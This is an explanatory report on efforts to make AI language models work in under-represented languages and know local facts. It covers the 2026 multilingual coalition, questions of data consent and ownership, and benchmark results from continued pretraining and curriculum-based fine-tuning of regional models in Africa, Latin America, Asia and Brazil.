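On 21 September 2026, 60 organisations committed to making AI work in more languages. They want an estimated 3.4 billion speakers of under-represented languages to be able to use AI tools in their own language and voice within five years. The Gates Foundation's *Global organizations announce five-year goal to help more than 3 billion people* (2026) lists the signatories, which include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, the OpenAI Foundation, BharatGen, the World Bank, a Senegalese ministry and the African research network Masakhane. Meta and the leading Chinese developers did not sign.

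The partners plan to build shared datasets under open licences, create tests to track progress, and turn the data into models and applications that any developer can use. They also promise to protect privacy, consent and data sovereignty (a community's or country's control over its own data).

When the coalition launched, its structure, governance and programme of work were undecided, and the partners gave themselves a year to settle them. Mark Suzman, the Gates Foundation's chief executive, told Pollard that a secretariat would track what each signatory had promised, and that the foundation might nudge partners to fill larger gaps. The week before, the foundation had committed $1 billion to AI projects in health, education and farming, but that money was not specifically for the coalition.

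The coalition's goal also concerns language rather than knowledge of places. Its effect on knowledge deficits will depend on whether its datasets contain local facts and its tests cover them. Some of the partners' other work addresses local knowledge more directly. Anthropic, for example, was already working with the foundation to improve its chatbot's data on local crops. Elizabeth Kelly, who leads Anthropic's work on beneficial uses of AI, acknowledged that the company's products lag in many African languages.

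### Consent, ownership and payment

The signatories do not all want the same thing from shared data. E.M. Lewis-Jong, chief executive of Mozilla Data Collective, calls it an "original sin" that many AI tools learned from text scraped from the internet. Her company runs a platform where communities can share cultural and linguistic data on their own terms, rather than developers taking it from the web without explicit consent.

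Community groups want control over the research as well as the data. At Masakhane, which has more than 1,000 participants from 30 African countries, local communities manage the research and development. CODI, the Coalition on Digital Impact, wants platforms to open access so that language communities and small organisations can build on the results. Stanford HAI recommends that communities help create and co-own AI resources, under rules that protect contributors while giving developers access.

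The AI companies that signed the coalition's statement, *Ensuring AI speaks everyone's language* (Gates Foundation), have accepted some of these demands. The statement calls for gathering data with consent and for returning value to communities through local ownership, training and support for local research. But it also calls for making non-proprietary data "open to every builder", which may be hard to combine with community control.

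If a Malawian community records its oral history and releases it under a fully open licence, any company, even one the community would have refused, can train on the recordings without owing it anything. If the community keeps the right to refuse, the recordings are no longer open to every developer. A licence that is free for local developers but charges large companies would be a compromise, though it would not be fully open either.

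Consent is also difficult to withdraw. The community can take its recordings down, but it can't retrieve copies that others have downloaded or easily remove what a model has learned from them. Agreeing to an open release therefore gives up more control than agreeing to a single use.

Payment raises a similar problem. A company could pay speakers for an hour of recording and then use the recording in every model it trains afterwards. In its statement, the coalition refers to value for communities but doesn't specifically promise to pay individual contributors. A fair share of the later profits would be hard to calculate, because each recording has only a slight effect on a model.

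National control leaves these questions open. Bal describes sovereignty as guaranteed access to AI, control over it and knowledge of what went into it, so that no war or tariff can cut India off. That protects India from foreign companies and governments, but it doesn't give speakers of a small Indian language a right to refuse BharatGen. Param-1's pretraining data included web crawls, and its fine-tuning data included transcripts of YouTube videos.

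Requiring consent could widen or narrow knowledge deficits, probably depending on the source. It would reduce the supply of text from pages already on the web, since nobody can track down millions of authors. Small newspapers in poor countries might be among the hardest to reach. But developers can't use an unpublished ledger or an unrecorded oral history unless someone agrees to share it, so better terms could bring in facts that no crawler would find.

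## Continued pretraining on regional text

Few regional projects can afford to train a large model from scratch, so most take a finished model and continue its pretraining on text from the region. This can teach the model both a language and the facts the text contains. It often greatly improves the model's command of the language, but the gains in local knowledge are less consistent, and researchers have measured them less well.

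### From a base model to a regional one

Yu and colleagues built AfriqueLLM, a family of models for 20 African languages, and concluded that general ability matters more than existing familiarity with the languages when choosing a base model. Before continued pretraining, Google's Gemma 3 12B averaged 54.8 on seven tests in those languages, while Alibaba's smaller Qwen 3 8B averaged 33.5. After continued pretraining on the same text, Qwen was slightly ahead, at 59.1 to 58.8.

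Training on regional text alone can damage a model's other abilities, so teams usually add replay, which is text similar to what the model originally trained on. The ideal replay is a sample of the original text. HTX and Mistral AI's *Phoenix-VL 1.5 Medium Technical Report* (2026) explains that HTX, a Singaporean government agency, could use such a sample for its model Phoenix-VL 1.5 because it worked with Mistral, the French company that built the base model. Most teams have no access to the original text and use public text in major languages instead. For example, AfriqueLLM's 26 billion training tokens included about 1 billion each of English, French, Portuguese and Arabic.

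The team then sets the learning rate, *η*, which controls how far each step of training moves the weights. In its simplest form, a step is

new weights = old weights − *η* × gradient

where the gradient is the direction in which the loss rises fastest. A high rate makes a model learn the new text quickly but also overwrite more of what it had. Yu and colleagues tried rates from 0.000001 to 0.0002 and settled on 0.00005. For the Southeast Asian models in AI Singapore's *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026), the maximum was 0.00003 with 30 billion parameters and 0.00001 with 120 billion.

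Continued pretraining takes much less computation than training from scratch. The computation needed is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens, so for a given model it depends only on the amount of text. LatamGPT, a Latin American model released in June 2026, started from Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and trained on another 300 billion tokens, about 2% of the 15.6 trillion that Llama had already trained on. Florez (2026) puts the cost at about $360,000 in *LatamGPT*, a set of slides on the project. AI Singapore's continued pretraining of the 30-billion-parameter model took less than five days on 32 processors.

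A base model's tokeniser can waste some of this budget. The tokeniser AI Singapore inherited breaks Khmer, Lao and Tamil into about five times as many tokens as AI Singapore's own earlier one did, so a billion tokens contain far less text. *Merge-Based Vocabulary Extension Stalls at the Pre-Tokenizer* (2026) tested adding Nepali words to the vocabulary as a solution. The larger vocabulary cut the number of tokens needed for the same text by more than half, but the models that kept their original vocabulary still predicted new Nepali text best.

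### African languages: better translation, little change in knowledge

Yu and colleagues tested several mixtures of text on two sizes of Gemma 3. The table gives results for translation, scored by a program trained to judge quality, and for AfriMMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test.

| Training text | Translation, 4B | Knowledge, 4B | Translation, 12B | Knowledge, 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 36.0 | 33.6 | 52.5 | 48.2 |
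| Ordinary text, mostly African-language | 62.7 | 35.4 | 65.8 | 46.7 |
| The same plus code, mathematics and translated text | 63.2 | 35.9 | 66.2 | 48.5 |

Training on ordinary text greatly improved the smaller model's translation but raised its knowledge score by less than 2 points. The larger model's knowledge score fell, as did its mathematics score, from 24.1 to 23.8. Yu and colleagues attribute these losses to catastrophic forgetting. They then added about 2 billion tokens of code and mathematics, along with 324 million tokens that GPT-4.1 had translated from English into 17 of the languages. The translated text covered ten subjects, including health and history, and also included worked mathematics problems. The additions raised the larger model's mathematics score to 30.9, but its knowledge score only returned to about its starting level.

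The translated text may have added little knowledge. The smaller model scored 36.1 with code and mathematics but no translations, no worse than with the full mixture.

However, these knowledge scores measure little of what a model knows about Africa. AfriMMLU consists of translated MMLU questions, so it shares the weakness of other translated tests. A model's score can rise or stay flat regardless of whether it has learned anything about a country such as Malawi.

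Qwen 3 14B's score on AfriMMLU rose from 39.7 to 52.2, while Gemma 3 12B's rose by less than a point after training on the same mixture. Qwen seems to have improved without learning much about Africa. AfriMMLU tests material from the American curriculum, and African web pages are unlikely to have taught Qwen enough of it to explain the gain. Before the extra training, Qwen had done better than Gemma in English and worse in African languages, so it had probably learned many of the answers already but couldn't use them in Hausa or Yorùbá. The added mathematics may explain part of the gain, since some MMLU questions need calculation.

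If that is right, AfriqueLLM is mainly evidence that continued pretraining can help a model use facts it already has. The gains depend on which languages are in the training text. A version of the newer Qwen 3.5 4B trained on the 20 languages did no better than its base model in five others, including Lingala and Wolof. When Yu and colleagues added 30 more languages to the training text, the average score across all tests in those five rose from 32 to 49, with no loss in the original 20.

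### How much a model forgets

Some of AfriqueLLM's models made these gains but got worse at English, which made up about 4% of the new text. Llama 3.1 8B's average English score fell from 68.1 to 60.6 and Gemma 3 12B's from 76.9 to 71.2. Qwen 3 8B's rose slightly, from 78.1 to 78.7, so the amount of forgetting can vary greatly between models trained on the same text with similar settings.

A larger share of English doesn't always prevent the loss. In the Nepali experiment, half of the text was English, yet every version of the Llama model ended up 1 to 2% worse at predicting English than before. Another base model became slightly better at English with a learning rate of 0.0001. A different rate improved its Nepali further but made its English slightly worse.

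LatamGPT may have lost much more. An independent evaluation, *What LatamGPT Knows (and Doesn’t)*, compared it with Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, Meta's chatbot version of the same base model. LatamGPT scored 45.8 to Llama's 61.5 on a Spanish version of a hard general test, and 78.8 to 88.8 on school mathematics. The evaluation describes forgetting as the most likely cause but not a proven one, because LatamGPT was also fine-tuned and its developers have not released the version from before that stage.

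On questions from Spanish medical exams, which depend heavily on factual knowledge, LatamGPT scored 51.2 to Llama's 50.4. This suggests that LatamGPT did not simply lose facts. The two tests on which it did much worse require a model to work through a problem and give its answer in an exact form. Fine-tuning also teaches those skills, so the gap may exist because Meta's fine-tuning was better. A team that wants to know what its model lost in continued pretraining should therefore test the model before fine-tuning as well as after.

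### Portuguese: ten billion good tokens against a hundred billion

Choosing regional text well can help at least as much as adding more of it. In *Curió-Edu 7B*, Almeida, Nogueira and Pedrini (2025) continued the pretraining of Llama 2 7B in two ways. They trained Curió 7B on 100 billion tokens of Portuguese web text from ClassiCC-PT. They trained Curió-Edu 7B only on pages that a classifier had rated as educational or scientific, making two passes over 10 billion tokens, which took a fifth as much computation. Neither run used replay.

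They did the same with a 1.1-billion-parameter model and tested all four on *PoETa v2* (2025), a set of more than 40 tasks in Portuguese. Guessing would score 0, and a perfect score is 100.

| Tasks | 7B, all text | 7B, educational | 1.1B, all text | 1.1B, educational |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 34.6 | 37.6 | 14.4 | 13.7 |
| "Brazil" | 36.3 | 40.3 | 9.9 | 11.5 |
| General knowledge | 37.6 | 46.5 | 19.3 | 17.6 |
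| Exams | 22.2 | 29.9 | −0.8 | −2.5 |

Both larger models improved on Llama 2 7B, which had scored 29.2 overall, and the one trained on educational text did better in every category. At the smaller size, educational text helped in some categories and hurt in others. Almeida and colleagues suggest that a small model lacks the capacity to benefit from more selective text. The small models also scored close to chance on exams, so differences of a point or two there mean little.

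The Curió paper does not define its "Brazil" category, though the name suggests the local knowledge test that AfriqueLLM lacked. Portuguese test sets often mix skills. An earlier collection, used in *Sabiá* (2023), included university entrance exams and a task that involved judging the mood of tweets full of Brazilian slang. A higher "Brazil" score could therefore come from reading Brazilian Portuguese better, knowing more about the country, or both.

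The filter could remove local facts without the loss showing up in these scores. A newspaper notice about a district hospital opening is not very educational, so it would probably be among the 90% of the text that Curió-Edu was not trained on, while a textbook chapter on the Amazon would stay. The filtered text is probably better for widely taught facts about Brazil, but it may well be worse for rare local ones.

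Longer training on Portuguese alone may also have made the model lose other knowledge. Between 20 billion and 100 billion tokens of unfiltered text, the larger model's "Brazil" score rose from 33.1 to 36.3, but its general knowledge score fell from 40.8 to 37.6. The drop is small and could be due to chance.

The paper gives Portuguese as 0.05% of Llama 2's training text, or about 10 billion tokens, but 0.05% of 2 trillion tokens is 1 billion, so one of these figures is wrong. Curió 7B trained on 10 times as much Portuguese as its base model if the token count is right, and 100 times as much if the percentage is right. Either way, the study shows what continued pretraining can do for a model trained on very little text in a language. It may do less for newer models, which have usually trained on far more Portuguese.

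Experiments on Québec French support both points. In *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?*, Khan, Khoury and Kosseim (2026) trained nine models, using only 30 million tokens in each experiment. The benefit depended strongly on how well the base model already understood Québec French. The content of the text mattered more than the amount, and literary text accounted for most of the gain. The models improved at understanding Québec expressions but not much at grammar, and whether the text was formal or colloquial determined which expressions they learned.

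### Regional models against general ones

For several years, regional models have beaten larger general models on some local subjects, though they have usually lost to them on most others. *Latxa* (2024) reported that a Basque model built on Llama 2 70B did better than GPT-4 Turbo on Basque proficiency and on questions about language and literature, but worse on most tests. *Sabiá-2* (Almeida, Abonizio and colleagues, 2024) reported that the Brazilian model Sabiá-2 Medium matched or beat GPT-4 on 23 of 64 exams.

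Several direct comparisons from 2026 show a similar pattern. Sabiá-4, from the Brazilian company Maritaca AI, had continued pretraining on general Portuguese text and Brazilian legal documents. *Sabiá-4 Technical Report* (Laitz, Almeida and colleagues, 2026) compares it with the leading general models of the time. Phoenix-VL 1.5 trained on a trillion tokens of text and images with extra weight on Singapore and its neighbours, and HTX compared it with models that anyone can download. For Latin America, *Leveraging Wikidata for Geographically Informed Sociocultural Bias Dataset Creation* (Karmim, Pino and colleagues, 2026) turns Wikipedia articles about the region's culture into more than 23,000 multiple-choice questions and tests PatagonIA, a model specialised in Chilean Spanish, alongside general models.

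The table sets each regional model's score beside that of the best general model in the same comparison.

| Regional model | Subject of the test | Regional | Best general model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabiá-4 | Matching passages to Brazilian federal laws | 97.4 | 88.6 (Gemini 3 Pro) |
| Sabiá-4 | Thirteen Brazilian exams | 86.6 | 95.0 (Gemini 3 Pro) |
| Phoenix-VL 1.5 | Singapore law | 86.4 | 61.4 (Qwen 3.5) |
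| Phoenix-VL 1.5 | Singapore's public safety agencies | 90.8 | 88.9 (Nemotron 3 Super) |
| LatamGPT | Latin American culture (CHOCLO) | 39.5 | 37.6 (Llama 3.1 70B) |
| LatamGPT | Latin American culture (Trueque) | 54.2 | 67.0 (Gemma 4 31B) |
| PatagonIA | Latin American culture, in Spanish | 82.0 | 85.4 (Mistral Large) |

Wherever the regional model won, the test came from the organisation that built the model or led the project, so the wins are on subjects the developers had chosen to cover. That doesn't make the tests unfair, since a developer who cares about Singapore law will naturally both collect text on it and test for it.

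The two largest wins are both in law, which is especially suited to continued pretraining. A country's statutes are all written down and in the public domain, so a developer can collect nearly all of them. General models have probably trained on many of the same statutes, but only a few times each. HTX and Mistral AI repeated Singapore's legislation up to four times in training. Their model was already well ahead of Qwen 3.5 on Singapore law, with a score of 76.7, before they trained it on questions and answers that other language models had written from official documents. That training raised its score to 86.4.

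This is good evidence that further training can strengthen a model's knowledge of rare facts. However, Laitz and colleagues don't say which base model Sabiá-4 started from or how many tokens it trained on, so part of its lead could come from the base. Their law test also only asks which of five laws a passage belongs to, or the reverse. On drafting documents for the Brazilian bar exam, which requires applying the law, Sabiá-4 scored 7.5 out of 10 and Gemini 3 Pro about 9.

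Most of LatamGPT's 8-point lead over Gemma on CHOCLO seems to come from its base model, which has more than twice as many parameters as Gemma, rather than from its regional text. According to the evaluation, the newer Gemma and Qwen models trailed because they had never encountered facts about, say, a Chilean dish, whereas LatamGPT had. But Llama 3.1 70B Instruct also beat them, with no extra regional training. The fair comparison is therefore with Llama, which LatamGPT beat by 1.9 points. On a test of almost 105,000 questions, that is about 2,000 more right answers, which is unlikely to be chance but is a modest gain from 300 billion tokens. LatamGPT's 2.6-point lead over Llama on Trueque, which has 500 questions, could easily be chance.

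PatagonIA still did better on Spain than on Latin America. In Spanish, it got 86.9% of the questions about Spain right, nearly 5 points more than for Latin America. Six of the eight general models had a wider gap, but Mistral Large's was only about 2 points. Karmim and colleagues write that PatagonIA doesn't outperform the general model GPT-4.1-mini, but in their results it scored slightly higher, 82.0 to 81.5. They give few details of how PatagonIA's developers trained it, so its scores are better evidence about a regional product than about continued pretraining.

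The Southeast Asian results show even more clearly that a gain need not come from new regional facts. On tests of general knowledge in local languages, AI Singapore's 120-billion-parameter model beat its base in all six languages. Its score rose by 29 points in Filipino, 7 in Indonesian and 4 or less in Malay, Thai and Vietnamese. Yet Filipino was the only one of these languages with no dedicated text in the continued pretraining. The improvement must have come from elsewhere, perhaps from later fine-tuning, which included Filipino and used a much larger model as a teacher. The 30-billion-parameter version got worse at the same tests in Malay, Thai and Vietnamese, even though it had trained on more than four times as much text.

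### Indian models and Indian culture

*Fluent but Foreign* (Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues, 2025), the most sceptical study of regional models, compared six models built for India with six global ones and found the Indian models no closer to Indian culture. Most of its evidence concerns values. On a map of survey answers about matters such as religion and self-expression, the average American was closer to the average Indian than any of the Indian models was, at least with ordinary prompts. This is a failure for products marketed as Indian, but it doesn't show that the models know little about India.

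Researchers tested the models' knowledge of Indian customs with 46 questions, such as which god Hindus worship in the form of a monkey. For four of the Indian models, they could also test the base model.

| Base model and Indian model | India, before and after | US, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, Gajendra 7B | 57% → 45% | 69% → 59% |
| Llama 2 7B, Airavata 7B | 57% → 52% | 69% → 70% |
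| Gemma 7B, Aryabhatta 8B | 50% → 53% | 82% → 74% |
| Mistral 3.1 24B, Sarvam-M 24B | 81% → 79% | 92% → 87% |

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that regional training displaces general knowledge without reliably adding local knowledge. They report all four changes on the Indian questions as statistically significant, but this probably overstates the certainty because they put each question to a model 120 times, with the options in different orders. 120 answers to one question are much weaker evidence than answers to 120 different questions. Gajendra's 12-point loss is stronger evidence of a real decline than Sarvam-M's 2-point loss, which amounts to about one question out of 46.

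The study also groups models trained in different ways under the label "regional fine-tuning", so it can't show whether continued pretraining in particular failed. It does show that a model can train on a lot of Hindi without learning more about Indian customs. That is less surprising if much of the Hindi was translated from English or was about other subjects.

### What it could do for the hospital's opening date

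Suppose a developer continues a model's pretraining on 26 billion tokens that include everything published in Malawi. If the date of Chisomo's opening appears only in one ministry report and one newspaper notice, the model will train on both documents again. They make up a far larger share of this text than of the original 15 trillion tokens, and less unrelated text follows to erase what the model learned from them. But two more exposures would add only a few points of accuracy, going by the results of Kandpal and colleagues. The developer would do better to repeat the documents several times, as HTX did with Singapore's laws, and to paraphrase them.

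If no published text contains the date, someone first has to transcribe the ledger, and even then one line gives a model very little to learn from. *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026) tested what helps a model learn from a new document during continued pretraining. Adding related background material, or material that explains what the document takes for granted, helped about as much as adding paraphrases of the document. Of the two, background material helped more with recalling facts, and explanatory material helped more with drawing inferences from them. For the hospital, this might mean adding pages about the district and Malawi's health service, though paraphrases would probably be easier to produce.

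If the model already gives the date in Chichewa but not in English, more Chichewa text may not help. AfriqueLLM's training text included Chichewa (listed as Nyanja), and its results suggest that such text helps a model use in Chichewa what it learned in English. The hospital needs knowledge to transfer the other way, from Chichewa to English. AI Singapore tried to connect languages in both directions by training on sentences paired with their translations. But when Yu and colleagues added paired sentences to the training mixture for Gemma 3 12B, its scores fell slightly on all four tests they used to compare mixtures.

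None of these regional studies counted how often the added text stated each tested fact, so their results cannot show whether a model learned a new fact, strengthened a rare one or began to use one it already had. A clearer experiment would train two copies of the same model, one on a mixture that included Malawian documents and the other on the same mixture with unrelated text in their place. Before any fine-tuning, researchers would test both copies in English and Chichewa on facts in those documents and on Malawian facts that the documents left out. If only the first copy improved, and only on facts in the documents, the text must have supplied or strengthened those facts. If both copies improved on everything, the cause would more likely be better use of facts they had already learned.

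The tests also treat each country or language as a whole. A model that can accurately answer questions about all of Brazil's federal laws might still answer poorly about how a family in a poor suburb of Recife gets medical care, and these tests would not detect that gap.

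## Fine-tuning on regional and school-curriculum material

Continued pretraining needs billions of tokens of regional text, but a team can fine-tune a model on a few thousand questions and answers. School syllabuses are an appealing source because governments have had experts list what people in their country should know. Models fine-tuned this way often do better on tests about the country. It is less clear whether they have learned new facts or become better at using the ones they had.

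### Two meanings of "curriculum"

In curriculum learning, developers put training text in a planned order, usually from easy to hard. The text can be about anything, whereas curriculum-aware fine-tuning draws on school syllabuses.

The evidence on ordering training text is mixed. In *Beyond Random Sampling* (2025), researchers sorted pretraining text by measures of difficulty such as variety of vocabulary. For three runs in which the model did best partway through, they shuffled the text used up to that point and retrained on it. The shuffled text led to better results than an ordinary random sample, probably because it left out the hardest documents, but the ordered text did better still. Because all three original runs got worse after their best point, a developer would have to know when to stop.

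*Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) found less benefit. Researchers trained Pythia models on data in random order and in three orders based on linguistic difficulty, and the models went through the same sequence of phases regardless of the order. Ordering the data by difficulty made training more stable for the smaller models, but this difference narrowed for larger ones.

Like re-weighting, changing the order of the training documents can't add a fact that is missing from them. It might help the model learn a rare fact if the relevant documents come near the end of training, as they do in continued pretraining.

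### Turning a syllabus into questions and answers

Yoo, Cho and colleagues (2026) describe CuCu, a system that turns a syllabus into fine-tuning data, in *From National Curricula to Cultural Awareness*. They applied it to South Korea's 2022 social studies curriculum because other subjects mostly teach things that are the same everywhere. The curriculum lists learning objectives, each with a note on what pupils should achieve. One objective for younger pupils is to identify recent social changes, such as low birth rates and ageing, and explore how they affect daily life.

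CuCu works in four steps:

1. Solar Pro 2, a Korean language model, writes a question for each objective. GPT-4o scores the question, and Solar Pro 2 revises it up to five times.
2. GPT-4o removes questions that are not specific to Korea. It rejects one about the general causes of colonialism but keeps one about how Korean society changed under Japanese rule. Of 357 objectives, 158 remain.
3. The system produces three wordings of each question, and three versions of each wording. One version mentions no country, one refers to "our" country and one names Korea. A Korean member of the team checks and edits them, and the system then translates the version that names Korea into English, Chinese and Japanese.
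4. Four open models answer every question at three levels, from young children to educated adults.

This produces 158 × 3 × 6 = 2,844 questions. Each has 12 answers, which makes 34,128 question-answer pairs, or 216 per objective, so the dataset covers far fewer topics than its size suggests.

The syllabus supplies the topics, but the facts in the answers come from the four models' weights. CuCu checks that each answer is in the right language, at the right level and relevant to the objective, but not that it is factually correct. One of the paper's sample answers gives South Korea's fertility rate for 2023 as 0.78, which was the 2022 rate. The 2023 rate was 0.72.

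Yoo and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen3-14B on the Korean answers for adults from these pairs and compared it with the same model trained on other material. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on CLIcK, a test of Korean culture, and on the Korean part of BLEnD, a test of everyday life in various countries.

| Training material | CLIcK | BLEnD |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.7 | 84.2 |
| TikTok and Reddit posts about Korean culture | 61.1 | 85.9 |
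| General questions translated into Korean | 61.5 | 85.3 |
| The text of the curriculum | 63.3 | 86.6 |
| CuCu with objectives written by GPT-5.2 | 63.6 | 87.0 |
| CuCu with the real curriculum | 66.2 | 89.1 |

Most of the gain did not depend on the real curriculum. General questions with no connection to Korea raised the CLIcK score by 2.8 points, and CuCu raised it by 4.9 when GPT-5.2 invented the objectives. Using the real curriculum added another 2.6 points, a difference small enough that part of it could be chance, especially if the researchers trained each version only once.

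Some of the facts may have been new to Qwen3-14B, because the models that generated the answers were much larger. But fine-tuning may also have made it more likely to interpret a question in Korean as being about Korea. A simpler version of CuCu that did not use GPT-4o scored 65.8 on CLIcK after training on only 1,030 examples. Those examples are unlikely to contain many of the tested facts, which suggests that the model mostly got better at using what it had already learned.

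### Textbook questions from Bangladesh

For *SOMAJGYAAN* (2025), Shifa, Shochcho and colleagues collected 4,234 multiple-choice questions, with the official answers, from Bangladeshi social studies textbooks and a commercial study guide for classes 6 to 10. Two students typed out the questions because software for extracting Bangla text from the PDFs was too inaccurate. The researchers got permission to use the books and paid the students 2 taka (about 2 US cents) per question.

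They fine-tuned seven open models on 3,600 of the questions and tested them on the other 634. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights *W* unchanged and trains a small correction to them:

*W*′ = *W* + *AB*ᵀ

*A* and *B* are narrow matrices with far fewer numbers than *W*, so training takes fewer computing resources. The table gives accuracy averaged over seven subjects, including history and law.

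| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| TituLLM 1B | 17% | 30% |
| TituLLM 3B | 22% | 35% |
| Mistral 7B | 29% | 31% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43% | 47% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 47% | 49% |
| Phi 4 | 52% | 56% |
| DeepSeek R1 14B | 56% | 48% |

Closed models did better even without fine-tuning. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 73%, GPT-4o 69% and Claude 3.7 64%. These models are now old, and stronger ones would probably score higher.

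The largest gains are weak evidence of improved knowledge of Bangladesh. Both versions of TituLLM, a model built for Bangla, began below the 25% that guessing would score if each question had four options. This suggests they often failed to answer in a valid form, and fine-tuning may mainly have fixed that. The gains of 2 to 4 points for other models could be due to chance, since a test of 634 questions has a margin of error of about 4 points.

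DeepSeek R1's 8-point fall is harder to dismiss. The model reasons at length before answering, and training on answers without reasoning may have weakened that reasoning.

The test also isn't designed to detect whether the models learned new facts. Shifa and colleagues tested the models on different questions from those used in training, which is the right way to measure general improvement. But if a model learned the date of a treaty from a training question, questions about other events wouldn't reveal it. To find out whether fine-tuning added facts, researchers would have to ask about the same facts in new words.

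### What a state syllabus leaves out

Much of any school syllabus covers material that isn't specific to the country. *PustakAI* (Sharma, Naik and colleagues, 2025) built questions from India's national syllabus for English and science, and tested models on them by prompting rather than fine-tuning. *Assessing the Pedagogical Readiness of Large Language Models as AI Tutors* (2026), a study of Nepal's school syllabus, concludes that models already know enough to act as tutors but don't fit the syllabus or local culture well. It recommends fine-tuning on Nepali textbooks and teachers' guides. This could help a model explain photosynthesis at the right level, with familiar plants as examples, but it might not teach the model much about Nepal.

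The local facts in a syllabus tend to be the ones a model is most likely to know already, because millions of pupils study the same chapters, and some of them, along with their teachers and exam publishers, put notes online. Malawi's syllabus would not include the opening date of Chisomo District Hospital or the bus fare from a village to its nearest clinic, though the fare may matter more to a poor family than the dates of colonial rule.

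A government also chooses what its schools teach about disputed subjects. South Korea controls islets that it calls Dokdo and Japan claims as Takeshima. One CuCu question calls for a brief explanation of why Dokdo belongs to South Korea, so a model trained on the answers learns the Korean position as fact. When the question was in Japanese, some answers used the name Takeshima. Some answers in other languages left out details of historical events such as the March 1919 uprising against Japanese rule.

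Yoo and colleagues treat these as failures, which makes sense for a model meant to represent South Korea. A system built on Japan's syllabus would presumably count the Korean name as the failure. The researchers did not filter out controversial topics or judge them independently, because they thought their judgments could introduce another bias. They warn that a model may amplify omissions or revisionism in the syllabus it learns from.

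They also note that their method suits South Korea because the country's borders closely match its culture. In a country with many peoples, a national syllabus may include much less about minorities, and fine-tuning on it could improve a model's average score for the country without serving those groups any better.

### Learning from corrections and preferences

Fine-tuning can focus on what a model gets wrong. In *CulFiT* (2025), Feng, Gao and colleagues gathered statements about different cultures from three existing collections and had a language model turn them into questions with reference answers. The model they wanted to improve then answered the questions. They split its answers and the reference answers into single statements and compared them, noting what the model had left out or contradicted.

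These notes became a written critique, which the researchers translated into languages relevant to the culture. In the first stage of training, the model received the question, its own answer and the critique, and learned to produce the reference answer. In the second stage, the model trained on pairs of answers and learned to make the better one more likely relative to the worse one.

CulFiT raised Llama 3.1 8B's score on a new test of 1,104 open-ended questions from 64.5 to 72.9, about the same as GPT-4o's 72.8. But Feng and colleagues built this test with the same method as the training data, so the model may have gained partly by learning what the reference answers look like. CulturalBench, a multiple-choice test from another team, is better evidence. On that test, CulFiT raised Llama's score from 66.5 to 73.1 and Qwen 2.5 7B's from 68.9 to 72.9, both well below GPT-4o's 84.1.

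The reference answers drew on the collected statements, so CulFiT could have supplied facts the models lacked. It could also have taught them to give more complete answers. The study did not check which of the tested facts appeared in the training data.

For *CARE*, Guo, Naous and colleagues (2025) assembled 3,490 questions about Chinese, Arab and Japanese culture and had native speakers rate answers from nine language models from 1 to 10. One question was what it means in Arabic to say that someone's face doesn't smile at hot bread. (It means the person is always frowning.) The researchers then trained models to prefer the highest-rated answer to each question over the lowest-rated one.

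Existing datasets had few questions about social norms or things locals take for granted, so international students wrote 646 more, using online posts about culture shock for ideas. This is a clever way to find facts that locals rarely write down, but people who study abroad are often well off, and what surprises them may include little about how poorer people live.

GPT-4o scored the trained models on 150 questions per culture, also from 1 to 10. The table gives each model's average before and after training.

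| Model | Chinese | Arab | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 7.28 → 7.61 | 4.61 → 5.06 | 3.78 → 3.97 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6.49 → 6.89 | 5.33 → 5.84 | 5.09 → 5.28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.78 → 4.88 | 3.30 → 3.86 | 2.63 → 3.11 |
| Mistral 7B | 3.53 → 3.61 | 2.11 → 2.38 | 2.34 → 2.35 |

Guo and colleagues conclude that models that start with more cultural knowledge benefit more, while weak ones hardly improve. Mistral fits this, but Llama started almost as low as Mistral in Chinese and gained more than any other model in all three cultures. Initial strength may matter, but four models are too few to tell.

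The kind of question made a clearer difference. Averaged over all the models and cultures, scores rose by 0.6 on everyday common sense and 0.5 on opinions about cultural subjects, but by only 0.3 on questions about particular things, such as a dish or a historical figure, and 0.2 on language and proverbs. The last two kinds depend most on specific facts. Results varied a lot within each average, but the pattern suggests that preference training improves judgment about what to say more than it adds facts.

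### Fine-tuning on translated material

The largest set of fine-tuning experiments on African languages used almost no African content. In *Bridging the Gap*, Alhanai, Kasumovic and colleagues (2025) paid people to translate two English tests into eight languages, including Amharic, Igbo and Shona, and added existing translations in Afrikaans, Zulu and Xhosa. The tests were Winogrande, in which a model must identify which of two people or things a sentence refers to, and three medical sections of MMLU. The researchers then fine-tuned more than 400 versions of Llama 3 70B.

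Fine-tuning in a language raised scores in that language by an average of 5.6% (apparently percentage points). Training on only 200 questions about college medicine raised scores on clinical knowledge by 17.4%.

The 200 questions are unlikely to have taught Llama that much medicine. Before fine-tuning, it answered 82% of the clinical questions correctly in English but averaged 41% in the African languages, so it had already learned many of the answers. Training in one African language also improved performance in others by 2.9% on average. Fine-tuning seems to have helped the model use existing knowledge and given it practice in the format.

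That is still valuable to someone who speaks only Shona. But the experiment provides little evidence on whether fine-tuning can teach a model about Zimbabwe, because the questions came from American tests. For about a fifth of the Winogrande translations, native speakers either found the text strange, incoherent or disrespectful in their culture, or were unsure.

Sahu and colleagues, who labelled cultural content in training data for *The Culture Funnel*, also ran two fine-tuning experiments with Tiny Aya, a model with 3.35 billion parameters. They translated 50,000 English prompts into the model's 66 other languages, producing 3.1 million examples. In the first experiment, they further trained the finished version of Tiny Aya on only the 15% of examples labelled as cultural.

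In the second experiment, they fine-tuned the base version on all 3.1 million examples, labelled with details such as country, subject and type of cultural content. The labels came after the prompt and before the answer, so the model learned to produce them itself. They compared this model with one trained on the same examples without labels. The table gives the change in percentage points on five tests.

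| Test | Cultural examples only | Labels on all examples |
|---|---|---|
| Social norms (NormAd) | +0.2 | +8.0 |
| Everyday knowledge (BLEnD) | −0.8 | −1.0 |
| Mathematics (MGSM) | −5.0 | 0.0 |
| Translated exams (Global MMLU Lite) | −1.6 | +2.3 |
| Social bias (BBQ) | 0.0 | +6.0 |

Neither method improved the model's everyday knowledge of different countries, which isn't surprising because the examples were translations of the same English prompts. Training on the cultural examples alone also made the model worse at mathematics, presumably because the training no longer included any.

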